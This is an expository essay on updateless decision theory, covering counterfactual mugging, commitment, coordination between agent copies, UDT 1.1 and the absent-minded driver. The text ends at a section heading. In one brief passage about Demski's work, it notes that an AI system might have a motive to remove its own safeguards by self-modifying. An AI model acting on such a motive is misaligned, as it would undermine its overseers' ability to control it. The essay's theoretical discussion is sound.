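Dai's second example is meant to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, S sees the colours drawn so far and returns a probability x that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ x if the ball is red and log₂(1 − x) if it is white, and it aims to maximise its average total score over all the orders in which the balls might come out.

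Suppose that S has seen some history of draws, with r red balls and w white balls left in the urn. It still gives weight to every possible order, including those that don't begin with this history. But in those other orders nothing calls S with this history as input, so they add the same amount to the average whatever S returns now, and they drop out of the comparison. Among the orders that do begin with this history, the next ball is red in a fraction r/(r + w) of cases. S therefore maximizes

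$$\frac{r}{r+w}\log_2 x + \frac{w}{r+w}\log_2(1-x)$$

and the maximum is at x = r/(r + w). This is exactly the probability that a Bayesian would reach by conditioning on the history.

In Dai's sample run the first two balls are red, and S gives red a probability of 5/10, then 4/9, then 3/8. The fifth red ball comes out on the seventh draw. From then on S gives red a probability of zero and loses no more points.

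An agent that updates makes no mistake if the worlds it rules out don't depend on how it responds to what it saw. Counterfactual mugging breaks this condition. The agent sees heads, but the balance in P("tails") depends on Omega_Predict(S, "heads"), Omega's prediction of how the agent responds to heads. The tails world, where the agent can receive $10,000, therefore stays in the comparison.

### Committing beforehand and refusing afterwards

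A decision theory is dynamically inconsistent if its followers would sometimes commit in advance to a different choice from the one they will make when the time comes. People are inconsistent in this way when they prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, but also prefer $100 today to $200 next week, because they have a taste for immediate rewards. CDT and EDT agents can be inconsistent in counterfactual mugging even if their tastes stay the same, because they update on the result of the coin flip.

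Nesov wrote that if such an agent knew of the deal in advance, it would want to commit to paying. It could do so by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega. If it then lost the coin toss, it would lose $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, so it would pay even if it followed CDT.

Whether a CDT agent would want such a contract depends on when Omega collects its information. Suppose that Omega scans the agent and later runs the scanned copy to make the prediction. The agent might get the chance to commit before the scan, between the scan and the announcement of the coin, or after the announcement:

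| Chance to commit | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | pay | pay | pay |
| After the scan, before the coin is announced | refuse | pay | pay |
| After the coin is announced | refuse | refuse | pay |

Before the scan, a commitment causes the copy to be committed too, so a CDT agent values it at $4,950. After the scan, the agent can no longer affect the copy, so it values committing at −$50, an even chance of losing $100 for no return. An EDT agent still wants to commit after the scan if it treats its own decision as strong evidence about the copy's. Once it knows that the coin has landed on the losing side, it also knows that the copy has no prize to win, so it refuses.

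*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a post from 2026, distinguishes four ways an agent can relate its earlier choices to its later ones. A *naive* agent solves the problem again at each point, so in the mugging it may plan to pay and then refuse. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would refuse and looks for something like Nesov's contract. A *resolute* agent updates its beliefs but carries out a plan it made earlier. An *updateless* agent chooses its strategy from the standpoint it had before the observation.

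Resolute and updateless agents often behave alike, but not in Nesov's problem. The agent first hears of the deal when Omega asks for the money, so a resolute agent has no earlier plan to carry out, while an updateless agent can still work out which plan would have been best.

### An agent that may be the simulation

Some agents can reach the same answer while updating on everything they see. Suppose that Omega runs a copy of the agent only when the coin lands on the winning side, and that it tells the copy the coin has landed on the losing side. An agent that hears this news can't tell whether it is the real agent or the copy. If it gives each possibility a probability of one half, and cares about the real agent's money in either case, paying is worth

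$$0.5 \times \$10{,}000 - 0.5 \times \$100 = \$4{,}950$$

This is the same calculation the updateless agent makes, but here CDT can endorse it because the copy's answer causes Omega to pay. The agent should pay if it thinks the chance that it is the copy is greater than 1 in 101.

The method works only if the predictor runs something the agent could mistake for itself. Omega might instead examine the agent's code or compare it with similar agents. The method can also count one prize more than once. Suppose that Omega asks for $101 on the losing side, and that on the winning side it runs two copies of the agent and awards $100 only if both agree to pay. Under the prior, agreeing is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50. But an agent that gives equal probability to being the real agent or either copy, and takes the other copy's payment for granted, values paying at ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33.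 It accepts this bad deal because each copy counts the whole prize as the result of its own payment.

Schwarz rejects this line of thought. In 2020 a reader pointed him to the argument that someone who seems to be facing a blackmailer may exist only as a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. He replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

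### Costly threats and the payer who gets nothing

The best strategy and the best act can also differ in ordinary game theory. In an example from LessWrong, Alice has threatened to beat Bob if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her $50 and carrying out the threat costs her the equivalent of another $200. Bob always steals from people who let him off, but he steals only one time in twenty from people who retaliate. Being someone who lets him off therefore costs Alice $50, while being someone who retaliates costs her an average of 0.05 × $250 = $12.50.

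If Bob never stole from people who retaliate, "Alice retaliates and Bob doesn't steal" would be a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither of them could do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists often also require an equilibrium to be *subgame perfect*, meaning that the strategies remain best replies from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. Alice's strategy fails this requirement because, after a theft, she would do better to let Bob go. UDT drops the requirement and judges Alice's strategy as a whole.

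According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging. They also resist simple forms of blackmail and reject bad offers in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing.

Counterfactual mugging is harder to accept than the other problems because the agent who pays gets nothing for it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a man is dying in a desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 on arrival. At the cash machine he could keep the money, but he is alive only because he is someone who pays. The agent asked to pay in counterfactual mugging has received no such benefit, because its willingness to pay would have been rewarded only if Omega's coin had landed the other way.

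### The case against paying

The agent knows that the coin has landed and that the $10,000 is out of reach. A commenter on Nesov's post objected that the calculation with two equal chances describes a different situation from the one the agent is in. On this view, paying because of that calculation looks like acting on out-of-date information.

One reply in the same thread appeals to the sort of person one would want to be. If Omega turned up and apologized that it would have handed over $10,000 but had predicted a refusal, anyone would wish to have been the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, this visit is as likely as the one in which Omega asks for payment, so it is better to be that sort of person. The commenter adds that being the sort of person who does X in situation Y means doing X when Y comes up.

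Another commenter offered a more familiar case. A company is selling its last two lottery tickets for $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would agree that they owe Bob $100, although they now know that the ticket was worthless. But one reason to repay Bob is that he may do you another favour, whereas Omega will never come back. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. In Nesov's problem, Omega explicitly rewards only someone who would have paid after losing.

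Supporters of UDT also argue that an agent able to rewrite itself before meeting any Omegas would rewrite itself to pay. In the comments on his own post, Dai put this as a rule that S should do what its creator would want. S should return the output its creator would have listed for the input it received, if the creator had had unlimited time to write a table of the best output for every possible input. For the losing side of the coin, the creator would enter "give $100".

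In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies the more general question of which properties of an agent survive when it is free to change itself, and works out basic results for several versions of UDT. His interest comes from AI safety, where a safeguard is of little use if the system has a motive to remove it. An agent that would refuse to pay Omega after losing the coin toss has a similar motive to change itself, since before the toss it would prefer to be an agent that pays.

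A defender of CDT can accept all of this. The ability to bind oneself would be valuable, and an agent without it is unlucky, but it doesn't follow that the agent should act as though it had been bound. Self-modification also gives the CDT agent no reason to pay if it learns about the deal and the result of the coin toss at the same time.

The objection that refusing is better once the coin has landed doesn't apply to a symmetric version of the problem. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that pays either way gets $9,900 for certain, while an agent that ignores the outcome that didn't occur refuses either way and gets nothing.

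The objector can reply that the two requests are so alike that an agent may regard its decision now as settling what it would have done in the other case, and may pay for that reason without being updateless. Changing one of the requests to $200 weakens this link, because the agent could then consistently pay in one case and refuse in the other. Even so, an agent that pays in the symmetric version also receives money, unlike in Nesov's version, and that is the difference that matters most to the objector.

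Deciding which prior to use is also difficult. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega and asks for nothing. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. With Nesov's stakes, the expected value of a policy of paying is $4,950 × (1 − p) and that of refusing is $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

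An updateless agent that has just met Omega can't use the meeting to dismiss No-mega as a fantasy. An agent that did so would need a reason not to use the coin to rule out the prize as well. The updateless agent pays only if, before it met either of them, it thought Omega was sufficiently more likely than No-mega. It can't base that belief on having met Omega and not No-mega, even though doing so seems reasonable.

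### Which agents do better

In Schwarz's main case, a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and nothing like this will ever happen to you again. The blackmailer is very good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, you should not pay, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz finds this "insane", since not being blackmailed is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, so he turns to the claim that FDT agents do better.

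Whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on which situations we count. If both are already being blackmailed, the CDT agent loses $1 and the FDT agent is ruined. Over their whole lives, the FDT agent may come out ahead because it is rarely blackmailed. The result of counterfactual mugging also depends on what we count. Agents who refuse to pay are $100 richer if we count only those who lost the coin toss, but agents who pay average $4,950 more if we count both outcomes.

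Schwarz grants that the second comparison is the right one for an engineer who wants to build an agent that will prosper, but adds that the result depends on the agent's surroundings, since someone might set out to punish FDT agents. When a commenter pressed him in 2019, he said that a better test was how a theory performs across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, though he couldn't prove that this test was better.

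Supporters usually answer that a theory should be judged only on fair problems. Arbital describes the fair problems for updateless theories as those in which the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any observation it might receive. A narrower class would include only problems in which the payoff depends on behaviour given the observations the agent actually receives. Counterfactual mugging belongs only to the wider class, because an agent on the winning side gets paid for what it would have done on the losing side. Schwarz complained that FDT's notion of a fair problem was tailored to FDT. The choice between these two classes partly supports his complaint, because someone who thinks the agent should ignore the other side of the coin has no reason to accept the wider class.

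He also points out that changing what agents care about is another way to make them resist blackmail. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, so a good predictor will leave it alone. To pay in the counterfactual mugging, the agent would need a less common motive than pride, such as a dislike of breaking promises that it never made but would have been glad to make.

### Keeping faith with an earlier self

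Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) bases its theory on something like this attitude. Everyone agrees that committing in advance can be useful, so Schmied argues that an agent should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent that has made this "great commitment" hands Omega the $100 out of loyalty to its past self. On this view, CDT may be right about which act is rational, while updateless theorists have instead been studying which commitments are worth keeping.

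He tests the idea on a deliberately horrible case, adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two boxes. The right box will cover your home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left box if he expected you to choose the right box on seeing a bomb, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You look into the left box and see a bomb.

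If you had committed to taking the left-hand box anyway, you would almost certainly have found it empty and faced no glitter, with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. If your earlier self thought that chance worth taking, the great commitment requires you to take the box with the bomb. One reader replied that he would give up a few hundred dollars for his past self but would not burn to death for him.

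Dai objected in a comment on Schmied's post that he didn't want to give up the word "rational" to make the theory easier to accept. He argued that rationality is part of what people ought to do, and that it is too early to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational when there may be a more elegant account on which we should always do what is rational. He also said he had little idea what concrete recommendations this family of theories makes. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments. He doesn't hold the commitment view, and thinks the debate eventually depends on metaphysical questions, such as whether the possibilities an agent has ruled out are real.

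Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's site, said that CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT the rational algorithm. He thinks Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act, and he compared this to the dispute over whether utilitarians should assess single acts or general rules. On his view, the two verdicts on the mugging are compatible, because refusing to pay is the rational act even though an agent designed to pay has the rational design.

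Demski argues against this kind of truce in *Coherent Care*. CDT and EDT start from what he calls a decision-point, a single moment with its beliefs and available acts. He thinks a decision problem should be a larger process into which one can put any decision procedure and see how well it does. The process may consult the procedure at several points, as Omega does when it works out what the agent would do on the losing side. If we judge procedures by their average results, and their expectations match what happens, then accepting Omega's deal is simply better.

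This would not persuade Schwarz, who denies that average results are the test. But Demski's second argument doesn't start from averages. He says that something is a single agent because its many parts and decisions share a purpose, as a heart and lungs do, so advice that sets an agent's decisions against one another is bad advice for that agent. A CDT agent that would pay $50 for a contract to stop itself from refusing Omega later has this kind of conflict.

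CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs. Demski acknowledges that UDT also needs a prior, and that it is unclear what a real agent's prior is. The problem gets harder if a mathematical fact replaces the coin, because we must then specify how much mathematics the prior already includes.

On Schmied's site, Yudkowsky raised a different problem for the great commitment. A CDT agent commits itself for the sake of the effects, so it considers only predictions that its commitment can still influence. If Omega scanned the agent last week, the agent will still treat that scan as fixed. Yudkowsky calls the result "Son-of-CDT" and says that it would lose every race to commit first. Schmied answered that nobody has yet predicted humans accurately enough for this to matter to them. Another reader noted that a commitment makes an agent updateless only about what it learns afterwards, which would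 rule out paying in many cases of counterfactual mugging. If the agent had already seen how the coin fell when it made the great commitment, it would have had no reason to commit to paying Omega the $100.

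## Two copies shown different numbers: choosing a whole strategy

S, the agent program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, chooses its output for each input separately. Dai had assumed that these choices would together form the best overall strategy, because S takes account of the logical connections between its outputs on different inputs. Counterfactual mugging could not test this assumption because it has only one request to answer. In February 2010, Dai found a game in which the assumption fails.

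Omega tells you that there are now two copies of you, numbered 1 and 2. Your number is 1. You must choose option A or option B without talking to the other copy. Each of you gets $10 if you choose different options and nothing if you choose the same one.

A person would soon think of a rule such as "copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B", and some of Dai's readers wondered what the puzzle was. He replied that the right answer was clear, but he wanted to know whether an algorithm that must also handle every other decision problem could reach it by considering logical correlations alone.

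*UDT1.01*, a series of posts on turning the theory into an algorithm, mentions a more practical case. Copies of one AI system are building something underwater, where radio works badly. To divide the work without swimming to a meeting place, each copy figures out the best plan for all of them and does its own part.

### What an output on one input leaves open

With utility set to the amount each copy gets, Dai's game is a short program:

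```
def world():
    return 10 if S(1) != S(2) else 0
```

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, both calls to agent() took no input, so supposing that agent() returns 1 determined both the choice and the prediction. Here the two calls have different inputs, so the program can return different outputs. Supposing that S(1) = A therefore doesn't determine S(2), and the value of world() can't be determined without S(2).

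UDT 1.0 leaves it to the mathematical intuition module to fill the gap. Dai considered the two answers it might give:

- **S(1) = A implies S(2) = A.** By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. Both outputs then lead to $0, so the agent sees no way to win.
- **S(1) = A implies S(2) = B.** By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both outputs now seem to lead to $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also chooses A, and they get $0.

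An agent that searches for proofs has the same difficulty. It would need a theorem of the form "S(1) = A implies world() = u", and there is no obvious way to prove one for any u.

The problem remains even if we break the tie between A and B. Suppose each copy gets $20 if copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, and $10 if they do the reverse. There is now a single best outcome, but supposing that S(1) = A still leaves S(2) open.

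In another variant, an experimenter tells each of two players to press one of two buttons, not necessarily the same one. Both players win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, but a proof-searching UDT 1.0 agent that hears "press button 1" can't easily prove that obeying leads to $500, because that depends on what its program does when it hears "press button 2". An agent that estimates probabilities would do better, since it would obey unless it thought that its obedience made the other player's less likely.

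Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory had the same bug, but he didn't understand that theory well enough to be sure. The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares later gave for functional decision theory also sets the algorithm's output for one observation x at a time, so it needs some addition to specify what happens on the other observations.

### Ranking strategies before consulting the input

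Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares every strategy the agent could follow. In this game there are four:

| Strategy | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | $0 |
| f₂ | B | B | $0 |
| f₃ | A | B | $10 |
| f₄ | B | A | $10 |

Each row gives both copies' outputs, so the agent doesn't have to guess what the other copy will do. The agent picks one of the two best strategies, say f₃, and only then looks up the output for its own input. Copy 1 outputs A, copy 2 outputs B, and each gets $10.

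Both copies have to pick the same strategy from the two that tie. If copy 1 picked f₃ and copy 2 picked f₄, both would output A, and if they picked the other way round, both would output B. Copies that each tossed a fair coin to break the tie would win only half the time, no better than ignoring the numbers and choosing A or B at random.

A fixed rule, such as taking the first of the best strategies on the list, solves this. The copies run the same code and don't use their inputs until they have chosen a strategy, so they choose the same one. UDT 1.0 can also break ties with a fixed rule, but it applies the rule to outputs, so a rule that favours A over B makes both copies choose A.

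This requires the shared part of the calculation to be identical in both copies. As one critic of UDT pointed out on LessWrong, instances of an agent may have different amounts of computing power, and one that thinks longer may reach a different strategy. The agent then needs a way to track how much computation each instance puts into the common decision.

As in counterfactual mugging, the agent doesn't need to plan beforehand. Even if a UDT 1.1 agent learns its number before it learns about the game, it ranks the strategies without using the number.

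### Ten dollars or twenty

In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing.

Whether UDT 1.0 takes the $20 depends on its prior. Suppose it has seen heads and thinks that it would choose $10 on tails with probability q, whatever it chooses now. Then:

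$$EU(\$10) = 10q, \qquad EU(\$20) = 20(1-q)$$

Choosing $10 is better if q is greater than two thirds. At q = 0.9, for example, $10 is worth $9 and $20 is worth $2. If the agent has the corresponding belief when it sees tails, it chooses $10 both times. Its pessimistic belief about its own choices is then accurate, and its experience gives it no reason to change.

UDT 1.1 compares the four strategies directly. Always choosing $10 yields $10, always choosing $20 yields $20, and the two strategies that choose $10 for one number and $20 for the other yield nothing, so UDT 1.1 chooses $20 whichever number it is shown.

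If UDT 1.0 assumed that its outputs on different inputs always match, it would earn $20 in the coin game, but both options would look worthless in the game with two copies. UDT 1.1 needs no general assumption about how its outputs are correlated, because each strategy specifies all of them.

### McAllister's formalization

McAllister puts both versions of UDT in the same notation. For UDT 1.0, he writes Dai's distribution P_Y as M(X, Y, E), the probability that the execution histories in E occur if the agent returns Y on input X.

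In UDT 1.1 the module takes a whole strategy f in place of X and Y, so M(f, E) is the probability of those histories if the agent follows f. With U(E) again for their utility, the agent computes

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

for every strategy f that it might, for all it knows, be following. It finds the strategy f* with the highest value and returns f*(X). The input appears only in the last step. An agent that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility, because it can look up every later answer.

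The game with two copies has one world program with four possible histories. AB is the history in which copy 1 outputs A and copy 2 outputs B, and the other three are named the same way. Under f₃, M(f₃, AB) = 1, the other histories have probability zero, and EU(f₃) = 10. The module can compute these values by running world() with f₃ in place of S.

UDT 1.1 removes uncertainty about the agent's outputs on other inputs, but the module still has to find hidden connections, such as the one to the predictor in Nesov's world2().

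### Can a better intuition save UDT 1.0?

In a discussion on LessWrong, McAllister argued that Dai's game didn't require a new version of UDT. The definition of UDT 1.0 places few limits on the module, so one can build an agent whose module makes these predictions:

| Input | Output considered | Predicted history | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | AB | 10 |
| 1 | B | BB | 0 |
| 2 | A | AA | 0 |
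| 2 | B | AB | 10 |

On input 1 this agent outputs A, and on input 2 it outputs B, so both copies win. Its predictions about the outputs it rejects are also sensible. If copy 1 had output B while copy 2 still output B, the history would have been BB, as the agent predicts.

Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had chosen the module's predictions to lead to the answer he already believed was right. With the same method, one could "prove" for any problem that some UDT agent chooses correctly, or that some UDT agent makes the worst possible choice. The module is supposed to be a general algorithm that works out consequences from the world program, so one can't simply stipulate its conclusions for a particular game.

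McAllister then tried to show that the winning predictions follow from conditions that don't mention winning. He proposed three:

- The module is certain which history would follow from each output.
- The agent gets the utility that the module predicts for the output it actually returns.
- If someone reached into the agent and changed its output on one input, leaving the other output alone, the result would be the history that the module predicted for the changed output.

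These conditions rule out every losing module in Dai's game. Suppose both copies output A. The second condition requires copy 1's module to predict a utility of 0 for A. The third requires it to predict the history BA for output B, because changing only copy 1's output would produce BA. BA is worth 10, so copy 1 would have chosen B, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument rules out both copies choosing B. The copies therefore choose different options and win.

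Nesov was dissatisfied because two kinds of module remain, one leading to AB and the other to BA. Nothing in the problem favours either, so he thought that a module with no other information should be uncertain between them. To be certain of AB, it would have to deduce AB from the problem, and he didn't see how it could. He conceded that a module might find some small consideration favouring one of them, perhaps by enough to decide the game.

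McAllister answered that a builder could choose between the two kinds by a simple tie-breaking rule, like the one in UDT 1.1. He wasn't optimistic that his conditions would be enough in other problems, and the coin game shows that they aren't. Suppose a module predicts that the agent will choose $10 whichever way the coin lands. It then predicts that the agent will get $10 if it chooses $10, and nothing if it chooses $20 on one side alone. These predictions are certain and accurate, and they correctly describe what would happen if someone changed one of the choices. The agent still gets $10 when it could have had $20.

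Nesov has the stronger argument. McAllister proved that a successful UDT 1.0 agent exists for Dai's game, but he needed a rule for building one without knowing the game in advance. UDT 1.1 provides such a rule for problems in which the agent only has to coordinate with itself. Nesov still expected someone to find a local solution, in which a copy that has seen its number reasons its way to the right output. Choosing a whole strategy starts from a point of view that the two copies share. Two unrelated players may also need to coordinate, but they have no such shared point of view.

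Dai made the same point with a harder game. Two agents, identical except in their preferences, each choose C or D. If they choose the same option, both get nothing. If they choose differently, one gets 4 and the other gets 5, depending on who chose which. Each agent prefers the outcome in which it gets 5, so the two no longer share a ranking of strategies.

Dai concluded that if logical correlations can't even get an agent to coordinate with its own copy, they are unlikely to lead different agents, each pursuing its own preferences, to a fair result. Many people had hoped they would. He suggested that one might instead have to specify a fair way to merge the agents' preferences, and then work out how to get the agents to join it.

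### The number of strategies

UDT 1.1 has many more options to compare than UDT 1.0. With |X| possible inputs and |Y| possible outputs, there are

$$|Y|^{|X|}$$

strategies, because the agent can choose any output for each input separately. With ten inputs and two outputs this comes to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, whereas UDT 1.0 compares only two outputs for the input it has received. With twenty inputs there are more than a million.

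The number of strategies grows much faster if the agent acts repeatedly. In *UDT1.01*, an agent makes a series of observations, and its strategy has to give an action for every possible history of observations. With two possible observations, two actions and four steps, there are 15 histories, counting the empty one at the start, and so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 strategies. With ten steps, there are 1,023 histories and 2¹⁰²³ strategies, a number with 308 digits. This growth is doubly exponential because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of histories.

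No search method can avoid this problem in every environment. For any strategy, one can invent an environment that gives a good outcome to agents that follow it exactly and a terrible outcome to all others. Trying similar strategies gives an agent no sign that it is close. The agent also needs to know from the start how the environment would respond to every strategy. An agent that updates could learn about its environment as it went along, but here all that information has to be in the prior, and nobody has explained where it comes from.

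*UDT1.01* attributes a decade of slow progress on UDT to this generality. It compares the problem to one in machine learning, where a learner has to discover which n-bit strings have some property. If the property could be anything, the learner has to see nearly every string to learn it. It needs far fewer examples if the property belongs to a suitably restricted class. The aim of the series is therefore to find restrictions on environments under which something like UDT 1.0 would work well.

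### When separate choices are enough

Making each choice separately gives the best total when the total is a sum of parts that each depend on only one choice. To maximize f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₃(z), one can choose x, y and z independently. Dai's urn example has this form because each prediction is scored separately.

The series generalizes this using *affine* functions, which are linear functions plus a constant. If the expected utility is an affine function of the probabilities with which the agent takes each action in each situation, then changing one of those probabilities has the same effect whatever the agent does elsewhere. The agent can work out that effect without knowing the rest of its strategy, so UDT 1.0 finds the best strategy.

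Dai's game fails this test. Let a be the probability that copy 1 chooses A and b the probability that copy 2 does. Each copy's expected payoff is

$$10\,[a(1-b) + (1-a)b] = 10a + 10b - 20ab$$

The ab term makes the function non-affine. Raising a changes the payoff at a rate of 10 − 20b, which is positive if copy 2 usually chooses B and negative if it usually chooses A. So copy 1 can't tell whether A is a good choice until it knows something about copy 2.

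The series also defines a weaker condition, calling an environment *locally affine* if, after any history, the probability of each next observation is an affine function of the agent's strategy. By the series' rough formulas, a general environment with two observations, two actions and four steps takes about two million numbers to describe, while a locally affine one of the same size takes about a thousand.

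But this weaker condition does not guarantee that UDT 1.0 finds the best strategy, as the series shows with a small example called the Surprise Game. An agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent chooses to fight. Each of these probabilities varies in a straight line with p, but the expected utility multiplies two of them together:

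$$0.5(1-p) + p(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.5p - p^2$$

The best value of p is 1/4, which gives an expected utility of 9/16. Always playing safe gives 1/2, and always fighting gives 0.

In the series, the agent looks for a good strategy instead of the best one. It starts with a guess about what it does in each situation, makes a small change that raises its expected utility, and repeats. In the Surprise Game this leads to p = 1/4 from any starting point. In a cruder version, the agent calculates only once and takes whichever action it would be better to take slightly more often. It fights if it thinks its chance of fighting is below one quarter, and plays safe if it thinks the chance is above that. If it is good at predicting itself, its estimate should hover around one quarter, and it will fight about a quarter of the time.

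In Dai's game, repeated small changes can also bring the copies to a winning strategy. If a is even slightly larger than b, the gap widens with each step under the formula above until copy 1 always chooses A and copy 2 always chooses B. But if a and b start exactly equal, both move to one half and stay there, and each copy gets an average of $5. The coin game has a worse trap, in which an agent that starts with less than a one-third chance of choosing $20 on each side of the coin improves its prospects by choosing $20 less often, and ends up always choosing $10. According to the series, such traps should matter less when there are very many situations to adjust, as they often do in machine learning, but it doesn't prove this.

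Affineness also helps with the worry that an agent that fixes its strategy at the start will be stuck with the mistakes of its ignorant earlier self. In a locally affine environment, one can measure how much an action in one situation influences the probability of an observation in another. An influence of 0.03 means that switching the action changes that probability by three percentage points. Roughly, the agent will mostly act to make its present situation go well if that situation's probability is higher than its action's influence on the first observation, and will mostly act to affect that first observation if the influence is larger.

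An environment that rewards one exact strategy and severely punishes any departure from it is dangerous for an updateless agent. If the agent's prior gives such an environment enough weight, the agent may follow that strategy forever, since no observation makes it drop the possibility. The influence of its actions on the start then stays high everywhere. Local affineness limits this influence if the formula must yield genuine probabilities for every strategy, because too much total influence would let some strategy push a probability above 1 or below 0. In environments that meet this condition, the expected number of times that the agent defers to its earlier self is roughly one at most, although in very improbable histories it may defer indefinitely.

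## The absent-minded driver: planning a strategy and judging each turn

The copies in Dai's game see different numbers, so they can follow the same strategy and still choose different options. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997), describes an agent who faces the same choice twice and can't tell the two occasions apart. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second exit leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

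The driver has only two simple plans, because he can't intend to act differently at exits that look the same. Always leaving yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so in the bar he should plan to continue. That plan takes him past both exits, so when he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by continuing. He knew he would reach an exit and his tastes haven't changed, yet he wants to drop his plan. If he then reasons that he would also have left at any earlier exit, he must be at the first one, where leaving yields 0, so he should continue after all.

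### A plan with a random element

He can do better by leaving the choice to chance at each exit. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The slope of this function is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 1.25 for tossing a fair coin at each exit.

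Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing can't beat the best deterministic strategy for an agent that never meets the same choice twice on one path. The agent's expected payoff is linear in the probability it assigns at each choice, so some single action there is at least as good as any mixture. The driver uses the same probability twice, which puts a p² in his payoff. The product ab in Dai's game with two copies came from the same sort of interaction between choices.

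Dai wrote the problem as a world program in a 2009 post, *The Absent-Minded Driver*. To let the agent S randomize, he gave it a random string as input at each exit. A shorter program that does the same is:

```
def world(i, j):
    if S(i) == "EXIT":
        return 0
    return 4 if S(j) == "EXIT" else 1
```

S can't tell from the strings i and j which exit it has reached. It averages the payoff over all possible pairs of strings and finds that it should return "EXIT" for one third of the strings. It can do this calculation at an exit as easily as in the bar, so it doesn't need to remember a plan. It also doesn't calculate the probability that it is at the first exit. Dai thought UDT's answer was correct but not very satisfying, because that probability seems like it should matter.

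### Reconsidering at an exit

Suppose the driver follows the best plan on 300 trips. He reaches the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times, so whenever he is at an exit, the probability that it is the first is 3/5. In general this probability, α, is 1/(1 + p).

Now suppose he stops at an exit and reconsiders p, both for this exit and for any later one. If he is at the first exit, a new p is worth 4p − 3p² as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Together these give

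$$\alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p)$$

With α = 3/5, the original p = 2/3 gives the driver an expected payoff of 1.6, but p = 1/3 gives him 1.8. He seems to have a reason to leave twice as often as he planned. But if he did this on every trip, he would average only 1, less than the 4/3 he would get by keeping to his plan.

Changing p also changes how often he reaches the second exit, so α would no longer be 3/5. The only value of p he would not want to change, given the α that goes with it, is 4/9, which means he leaves with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this strategy time consistent, but its average payoff is only about 1.19.

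A commenter on Dai's post objected that the driver can't assume an α and use it to choose p, because α depends on p. Substituting 1/(1 + p) for α doesn't solve the problem. It gives (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is largest at about p = 0.53. Someone explained in reply that this formula counts a trip twice if it passes both exits, although the driver gets paid only once.

Another way to avoid the paradox is to change how the driver assigns probabilities at an exit. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember an earlier waking. "Thirders" count wakings and give heads a probability of one third, while "halfers" keep it at one half. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox arises only for thirders. A halfer driver keeps the probability he gave each complete trip when he was in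 the bar, and divides it among the exits that trip reaches. His expected payoff at an exit is therefore still 4p − 3p², and he still prefers p = 2/3.

A halfer can lose money in other problems. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a trip on which a fair coin decides whether an agent makes one stop or two. At each stop, someone offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if the trip has one stop and loses $1 if it has two. A halfer accepts every time, because he thinks his chance of winning is one half. He wins $1.10 on half his trips and loses $2 on the other half.

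### Holding the other exit fixed

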